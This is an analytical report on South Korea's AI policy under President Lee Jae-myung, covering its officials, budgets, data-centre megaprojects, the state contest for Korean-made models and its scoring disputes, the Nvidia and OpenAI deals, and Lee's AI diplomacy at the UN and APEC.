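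Financial News' *Massive Investment, Including a Future Fund, in a Super Budget* (2026) reported that the People Power Party accused the government of spending this windfall for show. Lee's government plans to save much of the money, keeping 116.9 trillion of the 162.3 trillion won in a new Future Response Fund in reserve. Still, the memory-chip business is known for booms and busts, and programmes that begin in a boom are hard to cut afterwards.

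### Who runs the policy

Lee recruited his two main AI officials from Korean companies. On 15 June 2025 he made Ha Jung-woo the first senior presidential secretary for AI. Ha had run the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, where he oversaw the company's language model, HyperCLOVA X. Bae Kyung-hoon, who headed LG AI Research, became science minister and now also has the rank of deputy prime minister. His ministry buys the GPUs and runs the national competition for Korean models, in which his former institute is competing.

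Lee chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, which replaced Yoon's committee on 8 September 2025. The standing vice chair does the daily work. The first was Lim Mun-yeong, former chief executive of an organisation called Future Transition.

Ha and Lim both left their posts to run for Lee's Democratic Party in the parliamentary by-elections of 3 June 2026. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*, dates Ha's departure to 29 April and Lim's to 6 May. Lim won a seat and Ha lost. Lee left both posts empty until 30 August, when he chose Ha, the former presidential secretary, to succeed Lim as vice chair, a post with the rank of minister. Park mentions complaints about a revolving door. Lee's chief of staff replied that Ha had helped to launch the committee and knew its work.

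Lee Hae-min, a former Google employee and a lawmaker from the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party, took Ha's old job in the presidential office. According to Jang Yu-mi (2026), in *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"*, the presidential office is meant to coordinate ministries, the committee to work on long-term strategy with outside experts, and MSIT to carry out the projects. However, according to Jie (2026), in *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*, Ha assigned long-term planning to the presidential office. People in the industry told Jang they feared duplicated reviews and slower decisions, and the conflict between the two accounts over who handles long-term planning suggests their fears were reasonable.

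On paper, the committee can do more than advise. Ha, who also served on an earlier committee on digital government, said this one can evaluate ministries and review their budget plans, which the earlier one could not. A separate council, chaired by the senior presidential secretary, includes an AI officer of vice-ministerial rank from every ministry. It monitors whether the ministries keep their promises.

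### The action plan and its first results

The National AI Strategy Committee's main product is its action plan of February 2026, which has 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to ministries. The plan covers 12 areas, from computing and talent to defence, culture and welfare. The committee gave every recommendation a deadline and assigned 121 of them to MSIT, far more than to any other ministry. Eighty-one recommendations were due by the end of March 2026 and another 185 by the end of the year.

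Those deadlines are stricter than they look in one respect and looser in another. The ministries had only weeks to meet the first batch, but many recommendations just tell a ministry to write another plan. Others are more definite:

- MSIT should obtain at least 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2028, two years before the earlier target.
- It should open a national institute for research on superintelligence by the end of 2026.
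- The industry ministry should plan how to raise South Korea's share of the world market for non-memory chips from about 3% to 10% by 2030.
- Where no market exists for licensing a work, AI developers could train on it first and pay later, unless the owner has refused.

The committee reported on its first year on 8 September 2026. Ha named the supply of GPUs to start-ups and researchers as its greatest success, but conceded that citizens might not yet see tangible results. The achievements listed in Financial News' *Supporting South Korea's Leap as an Indispensable Global AI Power* (2026) support that concession, because they are largely strategies that the committee helped to write, for manufacturing, humanoid robots, science and jobs. There were also some practical changes, such as a catalogue of defence data for companies and an increase in the number of cities testing self-driving cars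 from one to six.

### The computing centre, the megaprojects and Donghae

Lee inherited Yoon's plan for a National AI Computing Center. Two calls for bids in the spring of 2025 attracted no companies. The original terms capped private ownership at 49% and required that half the AI chips be Korean. Lee's government raised the private share to more than 70% and dropped the chip quota, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee Launched*. The government wanted 15,000 advanced GPUs through the joint venture by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030.

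The site is in Haenam, in the far southwest. In December 2025 the centre was among the leading candidates for the first round of National Growth Fund money (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't, private sector launch joint $102 billion fund* (2025)). Park lists the start of construction among the steps MSIT had taken by early August 2026. The concessions probably saved the project, but they removed public control and a guaranteed market for Korean chips.

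The three megaprojects that Lee presented on 29 June 2026, beside the heads of Samsung and SK, are far larger, with a total cost of 1,558 trillion won. Four memory-chip factories in the southwest account for 800 trillion of this, and data centres from companies including SK, GS and Naver account for 550 trillion (Theresia, 2026, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*). The data centres are to have a combined capacity of 8.4 gigawatts in the first phase. For physical AI, Lee set the goal of leading the world by 2030.

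The total is almost twice the national budget for 2027, and the 21.3 trillion won in that budget is little more than 1% of the total. These are overwhelmingly companies' plans, like the 65 trillion won that Yoon's government announced in 2024, and the companies can scale them back if demand for AI weakens.

Work has begun on one project, a data-centre campus that GS Group is building in Donghae, on the east coast. Lee attended the groundbreaking on 28 November 2026. The campus has a planned capacity of 2.4 gigawatts, split equally between two phases, and the first is due to start operating in 2029. The company puts the cost at up to 120 trillion won, including GPUs and memory chips, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race* (2026). Lee called the global competition "a silent war at the national level" and said the campus would draw early investment from foreign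 companies.

### Power, talent, big business and returns

Electricity may be the hardest constraint. Data centres with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity would use about 74 terawatt-hours a year at full load, or 13% of the roughly 550 that South Korea consumes now. The Korea Times reported that the state utility, KEPCO, still had almost 29 trillion won in accumulated deficits in mid-2025 and was approaching the legal limit on its bonds. KEPCO needs higher prices to pay for a bigger grid, but the government had frozen household rates since 2023 to hold down inflation.

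The government's main answer is to build data centres away from Seoul. In the action plan, the committee recommended varying the rules on grid impact by region to favour sites outside the capital area. A special law on data centres, due to take effect in March 2027, contains further incentives, according to Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished*. The 2027 budget proposal also includes 2.1 trillion won for power, water and industrial sites. Moving data centres relieves the crowded grid around Seoul, but the country still has to generate the power they use. Ha has concentrated on permits. He told Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, that they were holding up construction.

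South Korea also loses many of the specialists it trains. The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung's AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* (2025) ranked it fourth from last in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at keeping AI talent. The government is increasing the number of AI graduate schools it funds from 19 to 24 and has introduced a visa track called K-STAR to attract researchers. More graduates will not help much if the best ones keep leaving for better jobs abroad. Cheap access to GPUs might do more to keep them, since Ha says a shortage had prevented many developers from doing their research.

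Lee has raised the objection that big business gains most. In his November budget speech he said the country had to move from "growth for the few" to "growth for all". Ha made the same point about AI in his inaugural speech, according to iNews24. Lee and Ha can point to the southwestern factories, the spending on young people and poorer regions, and plans to let ordinary savers invest in parts of the National Growth Fund. Yet the megaprojects depend on Samsung, SK and GS, and few other Korean companies could finance anything on that scale. Lee's policy shares out some of the gains but does not make the economy less dependent on these groups.

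It is unclear whether the money will produce enough. By December 2025, ministries, local governments and companies had submitted about 100 proposals worth 153 trillion won to the growth fund, slightly more than the fund's total size. Korea JoongAng Daily warned that officials still had to work out which technologies were promising.

Bae says South Korea is on course for the top three. He can cite Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which credits the country with five notable models, up from one a year earlier and third in the world after the United States with 50 and China with 30. But South Korea's private AI investment was only about an eightieth of the American level, according to Jang Ji-yeon's policy paper for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Ha was more cautious than Bae in August 2026, saying the country still had to "join the leading group". He has promised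 that the committee will check whether the megaprojects, which its own chairman announced, lead to real investment and growth.

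## Korean-made models and Lee's dealings with foreign governments and companies

The state-funded competition for Korean models began in June 2025, the month Lee took office. American and Chinese companies already offered models, some of them free, that were better than any Korean one, and critics asked why the state should pay for more. Lee responded that month at a meeting with technology companies in the southeastern industrial city of Ulsan. He said that giving up on sovereign AI because ChatGPT exists would be like giving up rice farming because Vietnam grows plenty of rice.

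Lee's officials now warn that a country relying entirely on foreign AI is in trouble if the supplier cuts it off. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said in August 2026 that leading countries were coming to treat AI models as "national security assets", according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, wrote in September that the gap between countries with frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and those without it could become far wider. But he added that many industries need models that are cheaper, faster or more specialised, as Nam Hyun-woo reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026).

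Naver, Ha Jung-woo's former employer, had long argued for Korean-made models on the basis of language and culture. A model trained mostly on English text may know little about Korean law or history. Naver said in 2021 that it had trained its HyperCLOVA model on 6,500 times as much Korean text as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The argument is weaker now that the leading foreign models write fluent Korean, although fluency doesn't guarantee local knowledge.

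Lee also wants bargaining power. In San Francisco in July 2026, he said he wanted to make South Korea "an irreplaceable country", so that others would think nothing could be done without it. The country's memory chips are currently much harder to replace than its language models.

The strongest evidence against the policy comes from Bae, who conceded in September that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models, according to iNews24. Anyone can download and run these models for free, and nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy that a Korean company already has, so they answer part of the security argument. But the next version may not be free, and outsiders can't fully check how the developer trained it.

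### Five teams and a moving target

MSIT invited companies and research institutes to form consortia. Fifteen applied, and on 4 August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, the start-up Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. Kakao, KT, Motif Technologies, Konan Technology and the science university KAIST led bids that failed at the final stage, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*.

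The state put in around 200 billion won for GPUs, data and research staff, The Korea Times (2025) reported. The data support included 10 billion won of shared datasets and 2.8 billion won for each team's own collection, according to Particle.news' *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*. The government did not yet have enough GPUs, so it leased some from two of the competitors, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, for the other three teams.

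Each team had to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best models from the previous six months, so the target rises whenever OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a better model. The ministry planned to drop one team every six months until two remained in the first half of 2027. It moved the first evaluation from December 2025 to January 2026 because of problems running the GPUs.

### What counts as Korean?

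On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the competition's first results, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu. He cited a similarity of almost 99% between the parameters of the two models' "layer normalisation" steps.

These parameters rescale the signals that pass through a model. Developers usually start them all at 1, and they often stay positive and fairly close together during training. Ko's measure, cosine similarity, compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. Two long lists of similar positive numbers point in nearly the same direction even if they come from unrelated models, so a high score is very weak evidence that the models are related. Upstage made this point at a public session the next day, where it also showed its training records. Ko then apologised.

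Critics also noticed that SK Telecom's model resembled one by the Chinese company DeepSeek. SK Telecom replied that the similarity was in the published design and the code for running the model, and that it had trained the parameters itself. Naver's case was harder to defend because it admitted using a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, including the parameters Alibaba had trained. A vision encoder turns images into signals the model can process. Naver called this a sensible use of a standard component and said the core of the model was its own.

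On 15 January the ministry ruled that Naver had failed the originality test. The ministry's guidelines required models designed and pre-trained in South Korea, according to *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model*. Teams could borrow a published design, but Naver had kept parameters that a foreign company had trained. This distinction is workable, since parameters hold what a model has learned and designs circulate freely in the field. It would have been fairer to make it clear before the teams built their models.

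### The first evaluation and the extra place

The first evaluation gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert panel's judgement and 25 for user tests. LG AI Research came first in all three, with 33.6, 31.6 and the full 25 points. SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced. NC AI was eliminated because of its low score, while Naver Cloud scored high enough to advance but was eliminated for failing on originality.

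The ministry had meant to drop only one team, so it announced an extra call for bids, which the two losing teams could also enter. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reported the call and a ten-day period for objections. Naver and NC AI declined to try again. In February the ministry gave the place to Motif, a bidder it had rejected in August, and DigitalToday reported that four teams would compete in the second round. The rule change drew criticism, and Motif soon had complaints too.

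### The second evaluation

On 18 August 2026 the ministry dropped Motif, whose model had by far the best result on the best-known test in the evaluation, the Intelligence Index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The index combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills into one score. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif wanted to see the detailed scores and know whether users had been aware of which company made each model, but did not ask for its place back.

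The ministry had withheld the scores of individual teams to protect the companies. It released them on 27 August, after the other teams agreed, and Kim Hyun-ah (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives them in full:

| Part of the evaluation | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (25 points) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
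| State benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 185 members of the public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

The teams scored nearly the same on the state benchmark, which included Korean, mathematics, reliability and safety. The experts credited Upstage with running its model on chips from FuriosaAI, the company where Lee had opened his campaign. The two user tests appear to have decided the outcome, although Ryu said no single category had. Without them, Motif would have had 51.7 points out of 75 and come second, ahead of SK Telecom and LG.

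The scoring formula also affected the result. The ministry divided each team's index score by four, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to about 4 points. If it had instead given the best index score all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have finished third with 78.9 points and LG would have been eliminated with 77.6.

None of this shows that the result was unfair. The ministry had agreed the criteria with the teams in advance, and a model that people find awkward to use has limited value for industry. Artificial Analysis also found no evidence that any team had trained its model to memorise the test, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). But the scores were close enough that a reasonable change in how they were calculated could have changed who came third. The ministry should also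 have said whether the user tests were blind, because SK and LG are much better known than Motif.

The gap with foreign models is wider. In August, Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 63 on the same index, its Fable 5 62 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 61, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026). The three surviving Korean models scored 37, 35 and 31, between about half and three-fifths of the top score. The ministry said the 95% target would have required more than 57. Even Motif, with 47, fell well short of that, and American companies have released stronger models since.

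### A second, much larger project

The ministry responded by giving each surviving team about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs for the third round, up from 768. Renting them for six months costs about 40 billion won per team. In late August Bae questioned whether a contest designed 18 months earlier still made sense when AI was changing every few months, as Lee Gyu-lee reported.

In October, Ryu announced a separate frontier AI project. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, more than twenty times the original support for the five teams. About 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion for training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The state would take equity instead of giving grants, so that the public could share in any returns, and companies would have to match its investment.

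The goal is more modest than the old one. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026) reported that Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies and hoped to come close to the best Chinese open models. That seems more realistic, but a successful project might produce a model similar to those Korean companies can already download, though under Korean control.

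The old competition continues alongside the new project. Its third round runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry expects to choose the two finalists in mid-February. The finalists can keep adapting their models for industry or apply to join the frontier project, but they are not guaranteed a place. The ministry planned to open applications in December, before choosing the finalists. An outside expert from the earlier evaluation told Lee Na-yeon that this was bound to confuse companies.

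Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the country needs both projects. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that he expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier project's model and ignore the others if that project works. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned against paying twice for the same datasets. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the government's explanation that the world had changed. He wrote that "what was lacking was our strategy," since American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the first project began.

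Bae's best answer is that a bank or factory does not always need the largest model. He has also had to defend the new project's origins. Park Jeong-ha, a People Power Party lawmaker, said it could give one group of companies a monopoly on 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion of private investment. Bae told him on 23 October that Lee had not ordered the project, according to Seo Hyo-bin's *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (2026). Bae said the ministry had first considered giving it to the two finalists but switched to an open call to avoid favouritism. He could not yet say whether a new company would run it.

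Developers also need customers. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that after parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, people in industry and universities called on the government to become an early buyer of Korean AI. Without government purchases, the finalists would have to win over the firms that now use Chinese models for free.

### Foreign chips and foreign partners

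More than four-fifths of the public money for the frontier project would go toward Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, regards South Korea as the clear leader in sovereign AI and Nvidia as the idea's largest supporter. Nvidia benefits from sovereign AI because every country that wants its own models becomes another large customer.

The most famous agreement of Lee's presidency is with Nvidia. On 31 October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised South Korea more than 260,000 GPUs. Up to 50,000 were for the government, about 50,000 each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai Motor, and 60,000 for Naver. Yoon So-jin describes the agreement both as a promise of priority supply and as a supply contract. "Promise" is more accurate because the buyers still have to order and pay for the chips.

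Progress is easiest to follow for the government's share of 50,000 GPUs. The 2025 extra budget and the 2026 budget cover 28,000 of these, just over half. The other 210,000 GPUs depend on the investment plans of four companies. Korean officials and newspapers often say that the country has "secured" 260,000 GPUs, but that total includes planned purchases that have not yet arrived.

A data centre in Ulsan is further along. SK and Amazon's cloud division presented it on 20 June 2025 at the meeting where Lee made his remark about rice, and construction began that August. The two companies plan to spend about 7 trillion won, including about $4 billion from Amazon, and to reach a capacity of about 100 megawatts by 2029. The centre will bring jobs and computing power, but an American company will control much of what runs there.

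The agreements with OpenAI were looser. Lee met its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 October 2025. The same day, Samsung and SK signed letters of intent to supply memory chips for Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres, and OpenAI agreed to explore building data centres with them in South Korea. A letter of intent normally allows either side to withdraw. That month OpenAI also published an economic plan for the country, which quoted a central bank projection that AI could raise GDP by as much as 12.6% (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has an obvious interest in quoting the upper end of the projection.

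In April 2026 the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on joint work in life sciences, weather and climate, and on an AI campus in Seoul's Gangnam district. In May OpenAI announced a plan to give Korean public bodies and companies access to its latest models for cyber defence. South Korea and Japan were the first Asian countries in the scheme, according to Yoon So-jin. The plan is useful, but it supports the case for sovereign AI because OpenAI decides who gets access.

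The largest set of deals came during Lee's visit to San Francisco on 24 and 25 July 2026. At an event he attended, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies agreed on deals and partnerships with Samsung, SK Hynix and other Korean firms. A presidential official put their total value at 950 billion dollars, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity* (2026). That is roughly half of South Korea's annual GDP. The total includes both business deals and partnership agreements, and without a breakdown it is unclear how much of it is binding.

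American companies also depend on South Korea, because Nvidia's AI chips need advanced memory and SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it. This gives Lee more influence with those companies than a mid-ranked language model could. But SemiAnalysis says the country's AI ambitions may not match the interests of the two chipmakers' shareholders.

### Lee at the United Nations and APEC

On September 24, 2025, while South Korea held the presidency of the UN Security Council, Lee chaired an open debate on AI and international peace. He was the first South Korean president to chair a council meeting. Lee cited the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had compared today's AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to kill its owner. Lee said the cub could equally become a friend, like the tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*.

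Lee argued that AI could help monitor weapons of mass destruction and prevent conflicts, but that without control it could also spread disinformation, strengthen terrorists and cyberattackers, and set off an arms race. He thought stopping the technology was impossible and asked governments, companies and researchers to agree on principles for using it responsibly.

Lee's proposals were milder than some others made that day. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected any central international control of AI. Lee proposed shared principles with no new authority to enforce them, a position most governments could accept. The debate ended without a resolution.

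Five weeks later Lee hosted the APEC summit in Gyeongju, where he said South Korea would become the "AI capital" of the Asia-Pacific. The 21 members adopted a voluntary APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, which is mostly about growth and covers innovation, skills and investment in infrastructure. The United States and China both agreed to it despite their trade dispute, which was a diplomatic success.

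In February 2026 Lee's government signed a declaration on military AI at a conference in A Coruña, Spain. About 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it, but the United States and China did not. The signers affirmed that humans remain responsible for AI-enabled weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Yoon's government had hosted the previous conference in the series, in Seoul in September 2024.

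The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 named safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, and all three appear in Lee's speeches. He talks most about innovation and spreading AI's benefits, as in his "AI Basic Society" at home. His warnings about safety mostly concern war, crime and inequality. The ministers in Seoul had also worried about models that evade human oversight, and wanted to agree on thresholds for such risks. Neither Lee's Security Council speech nor the APEC initiative took up that work.
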